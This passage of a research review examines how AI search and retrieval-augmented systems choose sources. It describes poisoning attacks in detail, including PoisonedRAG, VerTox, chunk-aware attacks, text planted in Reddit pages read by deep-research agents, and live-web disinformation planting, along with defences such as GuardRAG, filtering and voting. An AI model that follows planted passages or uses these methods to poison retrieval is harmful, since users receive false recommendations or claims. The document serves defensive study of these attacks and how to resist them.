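| Tell it that a shop's address has no bearing on price | Song and colleagues | Almost no effect |
| Tell it that the avoided shop is usually cheap | Song and colleagues | Preferred shop chosen 7 to 23 points less often |
| Add the missing price to both products | Song and colleagues | Preferred shop chosen 3 to 28 points less often |
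| Hide source names and addresses | Song and colleagues | Weaker preference in every model |
| Tell the model to judge credibility and ignore repetition | Schuster and colleagues | Some improvement, usually not enough |
| Fine-tune it to answer the same way when text repeats, and add a credibility instruction | Schuster and colleagues | Effect of repetition down by up to 79% in one small model |
| Train it on choices where Amazon has the better product half the time | Song and colleagues | Amazon chosen about 50% of the time, down from 54–63% |

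General appeals to fairness did little, but supplying a missing fact helped. Giving the model a specific goal can also help. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price when choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. Telling the model that a shop it avoids is cheap does change its choices, but it is a bad fix because the operator may be replacing one unsupported assumption with another.

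For an operator who cannot retrain the model, hiding the sources is the easiest fix to try. The system could number the passages and add the web addresses to the citations after the model has answered. In most of the models that Song and colleagues tested, the web address caused most of the effect, so removing it alone might be enough. But hiding sources suits product comparisons better than disputed facts, because the source helps the model choose between, for example, a government registry and an anonymous post that give different birth dates.

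### What the search favours

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text can affect its ranking. In a keynote, *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, Potthast (2025) states that language models favour machine-written over human-written text during retrieval, but gives no figures, and tests support a narrower claim.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 embedding models on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The five models trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured the machine-written versions on nearly every dataset. The other eight gave mixed results. To test whether this training was the cause, the researchers trained three of the eight on the same kind of examples, and all three shifted towards machine-written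 text. On one dataset, the score of one model, Contriever, fell from 0.280 to 0.012. A score of 1 means the top five passages are all human-written, and −1 means they are all machine-written.

Their explanation is that the passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, so the ranker learns to favour fluent text, including machine-written text. The evidence for fluency specifically is thin, since its correlation with the ranking scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value. Other features of the text probably matter more. Still, two fixes based on the general idea reduced the bias. One balances the style of relevant and irrelevant passages in training, and the other removes the style-related part of the embedding at search time.

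Not every kind of ranking shows this bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword search varies in which texts it favours. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong bias towards machine-rewritten text when a language model graded passages for relevance. An operator can test a particular ranker by having a model rewrite a few hundred passages, indexing both versions and counting how often each ranks higher.

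AI search products also cite different sources from those that rank highly in an ordinary web search. Chen and colleagues gave four AI systems 1,000 requests for product rankings and compared the sites they cited with Google's top ten results. They measured overlap as the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Overlap averaged 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

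The AI systems also cited social media and forums less than Google did. These supplied 34% of Google's results for 300 questions about consumer electronics, but 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. Their sources were newer too, with a median age of 148 to 217 days for car-related questions, compared with 493 days for Google. Newer pages are better for current prices, but owners' reports of long-term faults may appear on the older pages and forums that these systems cite less.

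These figures cannot show which selection caused the difference. Gemini used Google's search and still shared few sites with Google's top ten, so query rewriting or the model's choice of what to cite must have contributed. Audits that compare commercial systems from outside generally have this limitation.

### Rewriting pages for AI answers

Publishers have noticed that AI answers are a new place to compete for attention. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source in it, while 15% of users who saw no summary clicked a result. A page now gets visitors from such an answer mainly by being cited in it.

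Editing pages to win those citations is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the methods, which include adding references, adopting an authoritative tone, moving the key evidence to the top and embedding instructions addressed to the model. Some of these edits also help human readers, but others only make a page look more trustworthy than it is.

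Whether the rewriting works depends on both selections:

*P*(cited) = *P*(reaches the model) × *P*(cited, once it has reached the model)

Suppose a page reaches the model for 50% of relevant questions and the model cites it in 30% of those cases, or 15% overall. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 35% but the page then reaches the model for only 40% of questions, the overall rate falls to 14%. A test that gives the rewritten page directly to the model would count this as an improvement, because it measures only the citation rate.

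Tests from 2025 and 2026 disagree, partly for this reason. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most rewriting methods largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the list the model receives, as traditional search optimisation aims to do, worked much better. The gains also shrank as more publishers adopted the methods, because they were competing for the same citations.

*SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested the whole path from search to answer. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that rewriting only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20, 16% less likely to appear in the top ten after reranking, and 6% less likely to be cited. The design probably exaggerates the harm, because every page had already reached the model before the rewrite. The test could therefore record pages dropping out at the search stages but not pages getting in, and a page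 that starts at rank 30 has much less visibility to lose.

*E-GEO* (2025) reported more favourable results for rewriting. It tested product listings on five AI systems and found that an automated method for improving the rewriting instructions beat all 15 hand-written approaches. The resulting strategy worked across products and systems. A rewrite can work for one wording of a question and fail for others, so the benchmark in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* uses one set of questions to improve a page and a separate set to test it.

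Wen and colleagues point out that these studies also allow different amounts of editing. One method may add a short phrase while another rewrites the whole page, so a higher score may reflect more freedom to edit rather than a better method. They propose that every test state which edits it allows and measure whether the user's task suffers. Operators need the second measure most, because a publisher's gain is harmless if the answer is just as good. *E-GEO* also offers operators a simple defence. Overt manipulation hurt the seller when the prompt included a clause flagging questionable content.

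### Deliberate attacks on the ranking

Ranking scores cannot show whether what a page says is false. This matters because, although publishers who rewrite a page usually want readers to find something real, an attacker may do so to mislead them.

In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write fluent but false passages that outrank the best genuine result. They trained against one ranker and tested on five others, including a commercial embedding model from Cohere. With one planted passage per question, the strongest version of VerTox ranked first for 68% to 89% of questions on average, depending on the ranker. A cross-encoder was the most resistant. The passages read naturally, so a filter for garbled text would miss most of them.

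The damage also reduced the accuracy of the answers, which fell from 70% to about 30% for two models on 100 questions. Giving the models ten passages instead of one did not help.

These figures describe an undefended system, because the researchers did not test spam detection, duplicate filtering or content moderation. A language model judged whether the answers were correct. VerTox applies to collections that outsiders can add to, and it assumes that the attacker knows the question and can see the current top result. An attacker on the open web would also have to get a new page indexed or add text some other way, such as by commenting on a page that already ranks well. The attack was harder when the genuine passage answered the question directly and briefly, so publishers of reference material have good reason to put the answer first.

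### Weighting sources by reliability

If matching the question is not enough, an operator could also score the source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried a simple version on 120 health documents. They multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source:

final score = similarity × reliability weight

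The weights were 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Across ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The researchers defined relevance by topic alone, so the gain suggests that high-weight sources in this collection also happened to fit the questions better, which may not hold in other collections.

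The method was much less effective against planted documents. Their share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and on two of the ten questions it rose. The test was also easy, because every planted document was correctly labelled as low-reliability. Planted documents with false labels were harder to suppress. An operator should therefore assign the source type from its own records and never take it from the page.

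The researchers set the weights by hand, based on their assumptions about health sources, and did not check the weights against any independent measure of credibility. Such weights can easily matter more than a passage's content. If the best match in the ten-passage example, at 0.84, came from a new specialist site that the operator had not yet rated, its score would fall to 0.29. The mouse study in tenth place, if it were peer-reviewed, would score 0.57 and rank well ahead. Even a perfect match from an unrated source would rank below any peer-reviewed paper with a similarity above 0.37.

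A new source may also have no way to raise its reliability weight. The researchers tried updating the weights after each question according to how useful the retrieved documents had been, but types of source that never reached the top five received no update, so the weight for "unknown" sources stayed at 0.35. Reliability weights can also disadvantage minority sources. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions can reproduce society's inequalities, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. Most models already favour institutions, and a reliability weight adds a similar preference on top.

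The case for weighting is still strong in medicine, where a popular false claim can do serious harm. An unweighted ranking is not neutral, since it may favour fluent writing instead. Gentler weights would give new sources a better chance but lose most of the benefit. On four of the questions, narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest weights from 0.65 to 0.25 cut the share of relevant documents from 80% to 55%. With no weights, the share was 50%.

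A better compromise may be to keep strong weights for four of the five places and reserve the fifth for the best match among unrated sources, labelled as unassessed for both the model and the reader. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and attackers would target the fifth place, so it suits a news or product search better than a tool for drug doses. The published source policy should include the weights, whatever they are, and name their owner. Publishers should be able to request a rating before their pages have appeared in an answer.

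## Testing and limiting the effect of planted documents

A planted document can change an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model then answers differently because of it. Its overall success rate is therefore a product, like a page's citation rate:

*P*(success) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(answer changes, once retrieved)

Many published figures give only one of the two factors, which makes an attack look stronger than it is. The factors also need different remedies. Source policies and better ranking lower the first, while filtering the results or weighing passages against each other lowers the second.

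### What chunking and reranking change

Much of the research builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds passages, usually five, that resemble the question and support that answer. The attacker knows the question's wording and, in the stronger version, the internals of the embedding model. Early tests used a simple search that compared whole documents with the question and gave the closest ones to the model.

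Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) reran PoisonedRAG on a simple system of this kind in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. The system gave the attacker's answer to 84% to 93% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. These rates are mainly of historical interest, because most working systems split documents into chunks and rerank the chunks. When the researchers added both steps, the same attack succeeded on only 12% to 17% of questions. The success rates of two newer attacks fell from 85–96% to 14–37%.

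To explain the drop, Nie and colleagues divided the similarity between the question and a planted document's best chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document. In their tests, chunks with a ratio of at least 0.70 reliably survived reranking. With very short chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, and none of the 100 documents they measured reached 0.70. Chunking had separated the text that matched the question from the text that answered it. With 512-character chunks, the ratio was about 0.39 higher, which puts a typical planted document close to the threshold. Operators who use long chunks should therefore expect less protection.

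The protection also depends on the attacker not preparing for it. Nie and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for chunking and reranking. It succeeded for 89% to 96% of questions on the full system, and for at least 70% even with the least favourable chunking they tried. The simulated attacker could practise on open models of the same type as the target's reranker, which is realistic because many operators use open rerankers. Chunking and reranking will therefore stop careless attacks, but they are not a reliable defence against a determined one.

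The November 2026 stress test by Sung and colleagues measured only the first factor, retrieval, at different levels of attacker knowledge. When the attacker had a question's exact wording, a single planted document always reached the top ten of a merged keyword and embedding search over scientific documents. Planting five instead of one pushed out genuine evidence, and the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 65% to 55%.

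For 162 longer questions, the researchers gave the simulated attacker only two random words from each question, about a fifth of its meaningful words. At least one of five planted documents still reached the top ten for 39.5% of these questions, and for 89.5% when the attacker had four words. A planted page on the open web would face far more competition than in this small collection, but keeping the exact questions secret is clearly not enough to keep planted documents out.

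### One page that many questions share

A *deep-research agent* splits a question into many searches and writes a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that on some topics the searches keep returning the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to many of them. Running many searches therefore may not dilute a planted text.

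Their measure of this is *recurrence*. For a page *u* and a group of related questions,

*ρ*(*u*) = number of questions for which the agent retrieves *u* ÷ number of questions in the group

An attacker who adds text to a page with a high *ρ* does not need to guess what a user will ask or which searches the agent will run.

The researchers tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions covering 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or choosing antivirus software. All three systems used Google results and GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from eight platforms for user-generated content, mostly Reddit. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products, so that video had a *ρ* of 1.

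The number of user-generated pages retrieved for more than one question varied widely by topic. STORM retrieved 48 such pages on cancelling Comcast but only one on weight-loss supplements, where the other two systems retrieved none.

Zhang and colleagues placed software between the search engine and the agent and did not alter any live page. The software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short excerpt the agent received, but only when the agent's own search returned a chosen page. The researchers then checked whether the report named the invented product or business. Because it did not exist, any mention almost certainly came from the added words, and no report named it when the page had not been retrieved.

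| System | Page retrieved | Product named, once retrieved | Product named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% in the paper's abstract is the middle column. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22% to 37% of the time. The paper describes retrieval as the bottleneck, which is true of Co-STORM's citations, because Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it was retrieved. For naming the product, though, the second factor was lower than the first in all three systems.

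The systems differ mainly in how they select text after the search. Co-STORM adds every excerpt to its store of evidence. STORM simulates interviews from several perspectives, and some of those interviews leave out the planted text. OmniThink uses only the three excerpts most similar to each section of its report, which filters out some of the planted text. When the researchers altered every page they could match in a subreddit (a Reddit forum), OmniThink retrieved planted text in 86% of runs but named the product in 20%. STORM retrieved it in 90% and named the product in 51%.

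The results also depended on the subject. Once the page was retrieved, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. Each topic had only about 16 questions, so these percentages are rough.

Longer pages weakened the attack but did not stop it. In another test, the agents received full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved, yet the reports named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved the planted text, and in 18% to 31% of all runs.

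After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of forums about medical supplements reported that people were already attempting such attacks. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from these forums. It retrieved the planted text for 99 of them and recommended a non-existent compound in 46 reports (10%). This rate is lower than for most other topics, but a false recommendation about supplements could injure someone.

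The researchers could not test commercial agents without publishing false text on the live web, so they counted citations instead. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, which cited one video for 19 different questions. They made up only 0.4% of the citations from OpenAI Deep Research, or three out of 748. Citations show only part of what an agent retrieved, but the large gap suggests that OpenAI's agent is much less exposed to this attack.

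Some features of the test favoured the attacker. The researchers chose each target page from the system's own search logs, whereas an outsider would have to estimate which pages recur. The model that wrote the planted text also saw 80% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and forum advice is common on the topics tested. The position of the planted text worked against the attacker, because it always came last on the page, where systems that shorten long pages are most likely to cut it. Nobody measured how long planted text would stay up on a moderated forum, so even a realistic rate would apply only until a moderator removed the text.

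Operators can use the same design to test their own systems. They can add harmless text with an invented name to a private copy of the search results, run each question with and without it, and log both factors separately. Some questions should be ones that whoever wrote the planted text has not seen. A small test can be falsely reassuring, because the true success rate could be about 3% even if none of 100 attempts succeeds.

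### Planted claims on the live web

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain describes a 20-minute test for the BBC. He published an article on his personal website declaring himself a champion hot-dog eater. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim by the next day. Some answers noted that the claim might be a joke, and the trick did not work on Claude.

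An invented title is about the easiest claim to plant because it falls in a data void, where no other pages contradict it. The test therefore does not measure how a planted page would fare against established reporting. But some harmful claims concern equally obscure subjects. Ticong notes that the BBC found similar tactics in information about medical supplements and retirement finances.

On 15 May 2026, Google updated its spam policy to mention "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Land points out that the previous wording mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. PPC Land (2026) reports that the update introduced no new rules, and that Google said it aimed to clarify that the existing ones cover all of Search. The policy warns publishers, but Google can act only on pages it has identified, and the policy does not cover other companies'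 products, such as ChatGPT.

Political operations have more money and patience than a single journalist. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian operation founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU. The researchers collected 3,000 responses from five AI models. According to the lead author's summary in *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), 16.6% of responses served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% engaged with its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The models cited the operation's content through 437 different links.

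Many of those links led to sites that repeated each other. Miller and his co-authors call this *synthetic laundering*, where one source is made to look like many. Earlier tests on invented facts showed that repeated text easily sways models, so this tactic could raise both factors at once. It gives the search more pages to find and makes the claim look better supported.

The effect on ordinary users is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, reports that 52% of the responses directly rebutted the claims. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with such stories about one time in six, but stresses that they were asked leading questions about made-up stories. Few people would ask a chatbot about such a story unless they had already heard it elsewhere. The 16.6% rate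 therefore applies to questions about the operation's claims, and gives little indication of how many users ever see those claims.

The blog also disputes that Russia built the sites to influence AI. Demos's evidence that it did includes the finding that 98% of the pages it audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. On its own, this is weak evidence of intent, since Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that few misinformation sites of any kind block AI crawlers. Miller told Euronews (2026) that Demos does not accuse companies that optimise pages for AI answers of waging information warfare for states.

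The Global Disinformation Index, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported a much higher figure. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. The two studies used different questions and definitions of failure, so the gap between 16.6% and 70% is not evidence that the problem grew.

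GDI suggests a regularly updated list of excluded sites. Like any blocklist, it would miss new domains. GDI also accepts that an answer can legitimately cite a hostile source if it identifies the source and puts its claims in context. A blanket exclusion would prevent such citations.

Individual cases show that planting can work, but not how often. In October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

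The size of a campaign is an even poorer guide to its effect. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid that firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. These figures measure effort, and measuring the effect would require finding out how often chatbots retrieved the site and whether their answers changed.

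### Filtering the search results

The simplest filter targets planted documents that copy the question. Sung and colleagues rejected any document that contained too many of the question's words, giving rare words more weight. A cut-off of 95% removed every planted document that repeated the full question. It did little harm to ordinary searches on the scientific collection, but halved the ranking quality on NFCorpus, a second collection about nutrition and medicine. Questions in NFCorpus contained only about 2.5 meaningful words on average, and a good document will naturally contain all of them.

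Lowering the cut-off to 40% caught most documents written by attackers who knew only four words of the question, but it also removed most of the genuine evidence. A reranker that favours variety among the results made no difference to how often a planted document reached the top ten.

Other filters flag unnatural text, since some older attacks produced garbled strings. Zhang and colleagues found that these filters don't work against text written by a language model. Their planted excerpts were slightly more fluent than real forum posts, so a filter for odd language would remove the real posts first. They also considered having a model check every retrieved page, which would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, but they did not test how many planted texts this would catch.

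Checking the finished report did not help either. Reports that named the invented product were very similar to clean reports on the same question. This comparison is not very informative, because the baseline was the similarity between clean reports on different questions. The similarity between two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline.

*GuardRAG* looks for a group of passages that resemble each other too closely. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, start from the observation that an attacker who plants several passages to support one wrong answer usually produces near-copies in meaning. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the genuine ones. The method works in three steps:

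1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates, keeping the higher-ranked copy.
2. It turns the passages into embeddings and measures each one's distance to its nearest neighbour. It sorts these distances, finds the largest gap between two consecutive values, and uses the middle of the gap as the limit for grouping passages. If this limit is too high, it leaves all passages ungrouped.
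3. It scores every group of at least three passages and removes the one with the highest score.

The score is

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

Suppose five planted passages have a relevance of 0.9 and an average distance of 0.2, while three genuine ones have 0.85 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the planted group scores about 8.1 and the genuine group about 2.9, so GuardRAG removes the planted group and the model answers from the remaining passages.

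In standard attacks, with five planted passages among the ten candidates, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 23–40% of questions without a defence and to 0–8% with GuardRAG. An attacker who split five passages into two differently worded groups did little better, succeeding on 6% of questions. An attacker who could see how GuardRAG responded and choose passages accordingly succeeded on 23%, compared with 77% without the defence.

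GuardRAG has no minimum suspicion score, so whenever it finds a group of three or more, it removes the most suspicious one, even if nobody has planted anything. In ordinary searches without an attack, Jiao and colleagues found that the whole procedure discarded 11% of the genuine passages. When several genuine passages said the same thing in different words, it discarded 36%, and answer accuracy was 72% instead of 90%. Reliable sources often agree, so this could happen regularly on well-established subjects. GuardRAG also cannot remove one or two planted passages that stand apart from the rest.

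The table shows what each filter costs. Ranking quality is a standard score between 0 and 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top.

| Filter | Tested by | Planted text that gets through | Genuine evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject documents with 95% or more of the question's words | Sung and colleagues | None if it repeats the full question; in the top ten for 22–78% of questions if the attacker knows four words | Ranking quality falls from 0.465 to 0.440 (science) and from 0.267 to 0.134 (nutrition and medicine) |
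| The same with a 40% cut-off | Sung and colleagues | In the top ten for 0.3–5% of questions if the attacker knows four words | Ranking quality falls to 0.082 and 0.065 |
| Block eight platforms for user-generated content | Zhang and colleagues | None from those platforms | 2.3 of 12.5 pages per question |
| GuardRAG | Jiao and colleagues | 0–13% of planted passages in standard attacks; 28% if the attacker adapts to it | 11% of passages in ordinary searches; 36% if they paraphrase each other |

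Blocking user-generated content lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking degrades reports, and they argue that their scores are insensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible, since a language model graded the reports and mostly rewarded good writing. The loss probably matters most for questions that forums answer well, such as how to cancel a subscription.

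### One vote per passage

An operator can limit how much influence any passage has without trying to recognise which ones are planted. The system gives the model one passage at a time, collects a separate answer from each, and returns the most common answer. A planted passage can then change only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, isolates passages in this way before combining the answers. ReliabilityRAG, from 2025, also takes into account how reliable each document appears to be.

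Voting allows a guarantee that does not depend on how clever the attacker is. Let the leading answer have *a* votes and the runner-up *b*. The worst thing that replacing one passage can do is to take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. After *m* replacements, the lead is at least

(*a* − *m*) − (*b* + *m*) = (*a* − *b*) − 2*m*

If *a* − *b* is greater than 2*m*, the lead is still positive and the answer cannot change. Any other answer started with no more votes than the runner-up, so it cannot win either.

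Suppose the answers from ten passages split 7, 2 and 1, so the top answer leads by five votes. Replacing two passages (*m* = 2) can reduce that lead by at most four, so the answer is safe, with a worst-case vote of 5 to 4. Replacing three could make the vote 4 to 5, and the wrong answer would win.

The operator doesn't know whether the ten passages already include planted ones, but the bound also applies when starting from the observed vote. If that vote is 7, 2 and 1 and at most two of the passages are planted, replacing the planted ones with the originals could not change the winner. The operator still has to assume a value for *m*, which the vote cannot confirm.

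The guarantee depends on some details of the system:

- *m* counts passages. If the system cuts one planted document into five chunks and retrieves them all, the attacker has five votes. Limiting each document, and preferably each source, to one vote prevents this.
- Adding a planted passage must not change the order of the others. Then each new passage pushes out at most one old one. A reranker that reads the whole list at once can break this rule.
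- The model must give the same answer whenever it sees the same passage. Otherwise the vote could change without any attack.
- The system must recognise when two answers mean the same thing. This is easy for a date or a name and hard for a long explanation.

Voting also needs passages that can answer the question on their own. If seven of the ten don't mention the answer and the rest split 2 to 1, the lead is only one vote, and a single planted passage could overturn it. Voting works worst on questions that require combining facts from two documents, because no single passage contains both. Running the model once per passage also takes more compute than running it once.

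These problems probably explain why voting did poorly when Jiao and colleagues compared it with their own method, ReliabilityRAG. With three planted passages among the ten candidates, GPT-4o using RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 24–30% of questions, about as often as without any defence (22–32%). RobustRAG helped an older model, Llama-2-13B, much more, reducing the rate from 68–74% to 20–33%. ReliabilityRAG reduced the rate to 12–20% across both models.

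Many of the seven genuine passages probably lacked the right answer, because if all seven had contained it, a simple vote would have gone 7 to 3 against the attacker. With five planted passages out of ten, the right answer can at best tie, even if every genuine passage contains it. ReliabilityRAG's rate then rose to 30–48%, and RobustRAG's to 30–76%. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which applies only when the lead is large enough.

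Other defences have also often failed to stop attacks designed for realistic systems. Nie and colleagues tested their adapted attack against four defences, including TrustRAG, which groups passages by similarity, and Astute RAG, which compares passages with the model's own knowledge. The attack succeeded for 65% to 86% of questions. A published defence rate is therefore most informative when the attacker in the test knew about the defence.

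GuardRAG can also conflict with voting, because voting counts agreement between passages as support, while GuardRAG may flag it as a coordinated attack. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, if the seven genuine passages were similar enough to form one group, GuardRAG could remove them all and leave the two planted passages with a majority. An operator who wants both methods should run the vote with and without GuardRAG's filtering, and send the question to a human reviewer if the results differ.

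Neither method can tell whether agreeing sources are independent. Synthetic laundering can make one operation look like seven sites with different wording. Counting votes by owner would help, but the operator must first find out who owns the sites. Finding the document responsible for an answer that looks wrong is a separate task that requires access to the system.

Voting does not protect against an operator who selects the evidence. Suppose a collection contains 20 relevant passages, of which 12 report that a drug failed and eight that it worked. A vote on all 20 gives "failed" by 12 to 8. If the operator blocks ten of the 12, the search returns the remaining ten passages and "worked" wins by 8 to 2. That is a lead of six, so the guarantee for *m* = 2 holds.

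The calculation is correct, but its bound covers only a limited number of replacements in the set that the voting system receives, and the operator made many more changes by filtering the documents beforehand. Removing documents from one side also makes the result look more secure, because the lead over the other answer grows. An outsider who sees only the ten passages and their votes cannot tell this collection from one in which the drug really did work in eight reports out of ten.

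## Measuring how selected evidence changes the model's conclusions

Ten passages that an operator picked for their conclusions can look exactly like ten that a neutral search found, but the two sets should not persuade a reader to the same degree. A short calculation shows how large the difference can be.

### What a sound reader should conclude

Suppose researchers have run ten independent studies of a drug. Each has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the drug works, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A reader who gives the drug a 50% chance of working then receives three of the studies, all favourable. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, multiplies the reader's odds by a ratio:

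new odds = old odds × *P*(three favourable studies arrive, if the drug works) ÷ *P*(three favourable studies arrive, if it doesn't)

Both probabilities concern the studies the reader sees, so they depend on how someone chose those studies as well as on how often favourable studies exist.

| How the three studies reached the reader | Probability if the drug works | Probability if it doesn't | Resulting belief that it works |
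|---|---|---|---|
| Someone drew three at random | 0.343 | 0.064 | 84% |
| A selector shows three favourable studies whenever at least three exist | 0.998 | 0.833 | 55% |
| A selector shows every favourable study, and the reader knows there were ten | 0.009 | 0.215 | 4% |

The reader can take the studies at face value only in the first row. In the second, the selector would probably have found three favourable studies even if the drug were useless, so they are only weak evidence that it works. In the third, the reader can infer that the other seven studies were unfavourable, which is strong evidence against the drug.

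Hand-picked evidence is even weaker when it is picked from a larger collection. With 30 studies instead of ten, the belief in the second row drops to 50%, which was the reader's starting belief. The web has far more than 30 pages on most popular subjects.

A reader who doesn't know the selector's method can average over the possible methods. If a random draw and the cherry-picking in the second row seem equally likely at first, three favourable studies should raise the reader's belief in the drug to 60% and their suspicion of cherry-picking from 50% to 82%, because cherry-picking produces such a set much more often than a random draw.

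### When silence gives the answer away

The third row illustrates a well-known result that economists call *unravelling*. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) credits it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. In this result, sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, and they may stay silent but cannot lie. The seller with the best goods provides proof. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers have something worse, which gives the next-best seller a reason to provide proof too, and so on until only the worst seller gains nothing by doing so.

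Milgrom and John Roberts applied the idea in 1986 to decision-makers who rely on interested parties. They showed that a sceptical decision-maker who knows what a biased source could have disclosed can reach the right decision even if that is the only source. Competition between parties with opposing interests can protect a less sophisticated decision-maker.

Retrieval rarely meets the conditions for unravelling, in which the model would assume the worst about anything missing and an operator would gain nothing by hiding bad news. A model that receives five passages usually has no way of knowing how many others exist. It also can't conclude that the operator hid a missing document, since the document may be absent for innocent reasons. The registry entry about the stopped CCR8 trial could be missing because the operator hid it, because a publisher blocked the crawler, or because it ranked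 sixth.

Full disclosure also depends on what it costs the sender. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that it remains possible as long as the cost never exceeds the value that the worst information would imply. Above that level, some senders do better by staying silent. In retrieval, each extra passage uses computing time and prompt space, so even an honest operator has a reason to stop at five passages.

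Intermediaries can also limit what is disclosed. In a model from *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (2025), an expert's information can pass intact through a chain of intermediaries who share the same bias, but an anonymous intermediary with the opposite bias prevents full disclosure. A chatbot's evidence may likewise pass through a publisher, a search supplier and an operator, each with its own interests.

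### How far arguments move a model

Unravelling also needs a suspicious reader, and current models don't seem suspicious enough. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt, but concluded that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates.

In a small test in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan fell from 0.96 to 0.51 after it read 25 statements for the hypothesis and 25 against. If the two sides were equally strong, they should have cancelled out and left the belief near 0.96, but the balance of the prompt almost completely replaced the model's earlier belief. The test covered only one hypothesis and used a 2024 model.

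*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models by showing them candidate answers and estimating how much weight they still gave their prior preferences. The estimates were between 0.20 and 0.65, where 1 would mean that the prior preference counted in full. All nine models gave their prior preferences less weight when the candidate answer looked like tool output than when it came from the user. Search results usually reach a model as tool output, so this is a reason to expect models to defer more in retrieval than in ordinary conversation.

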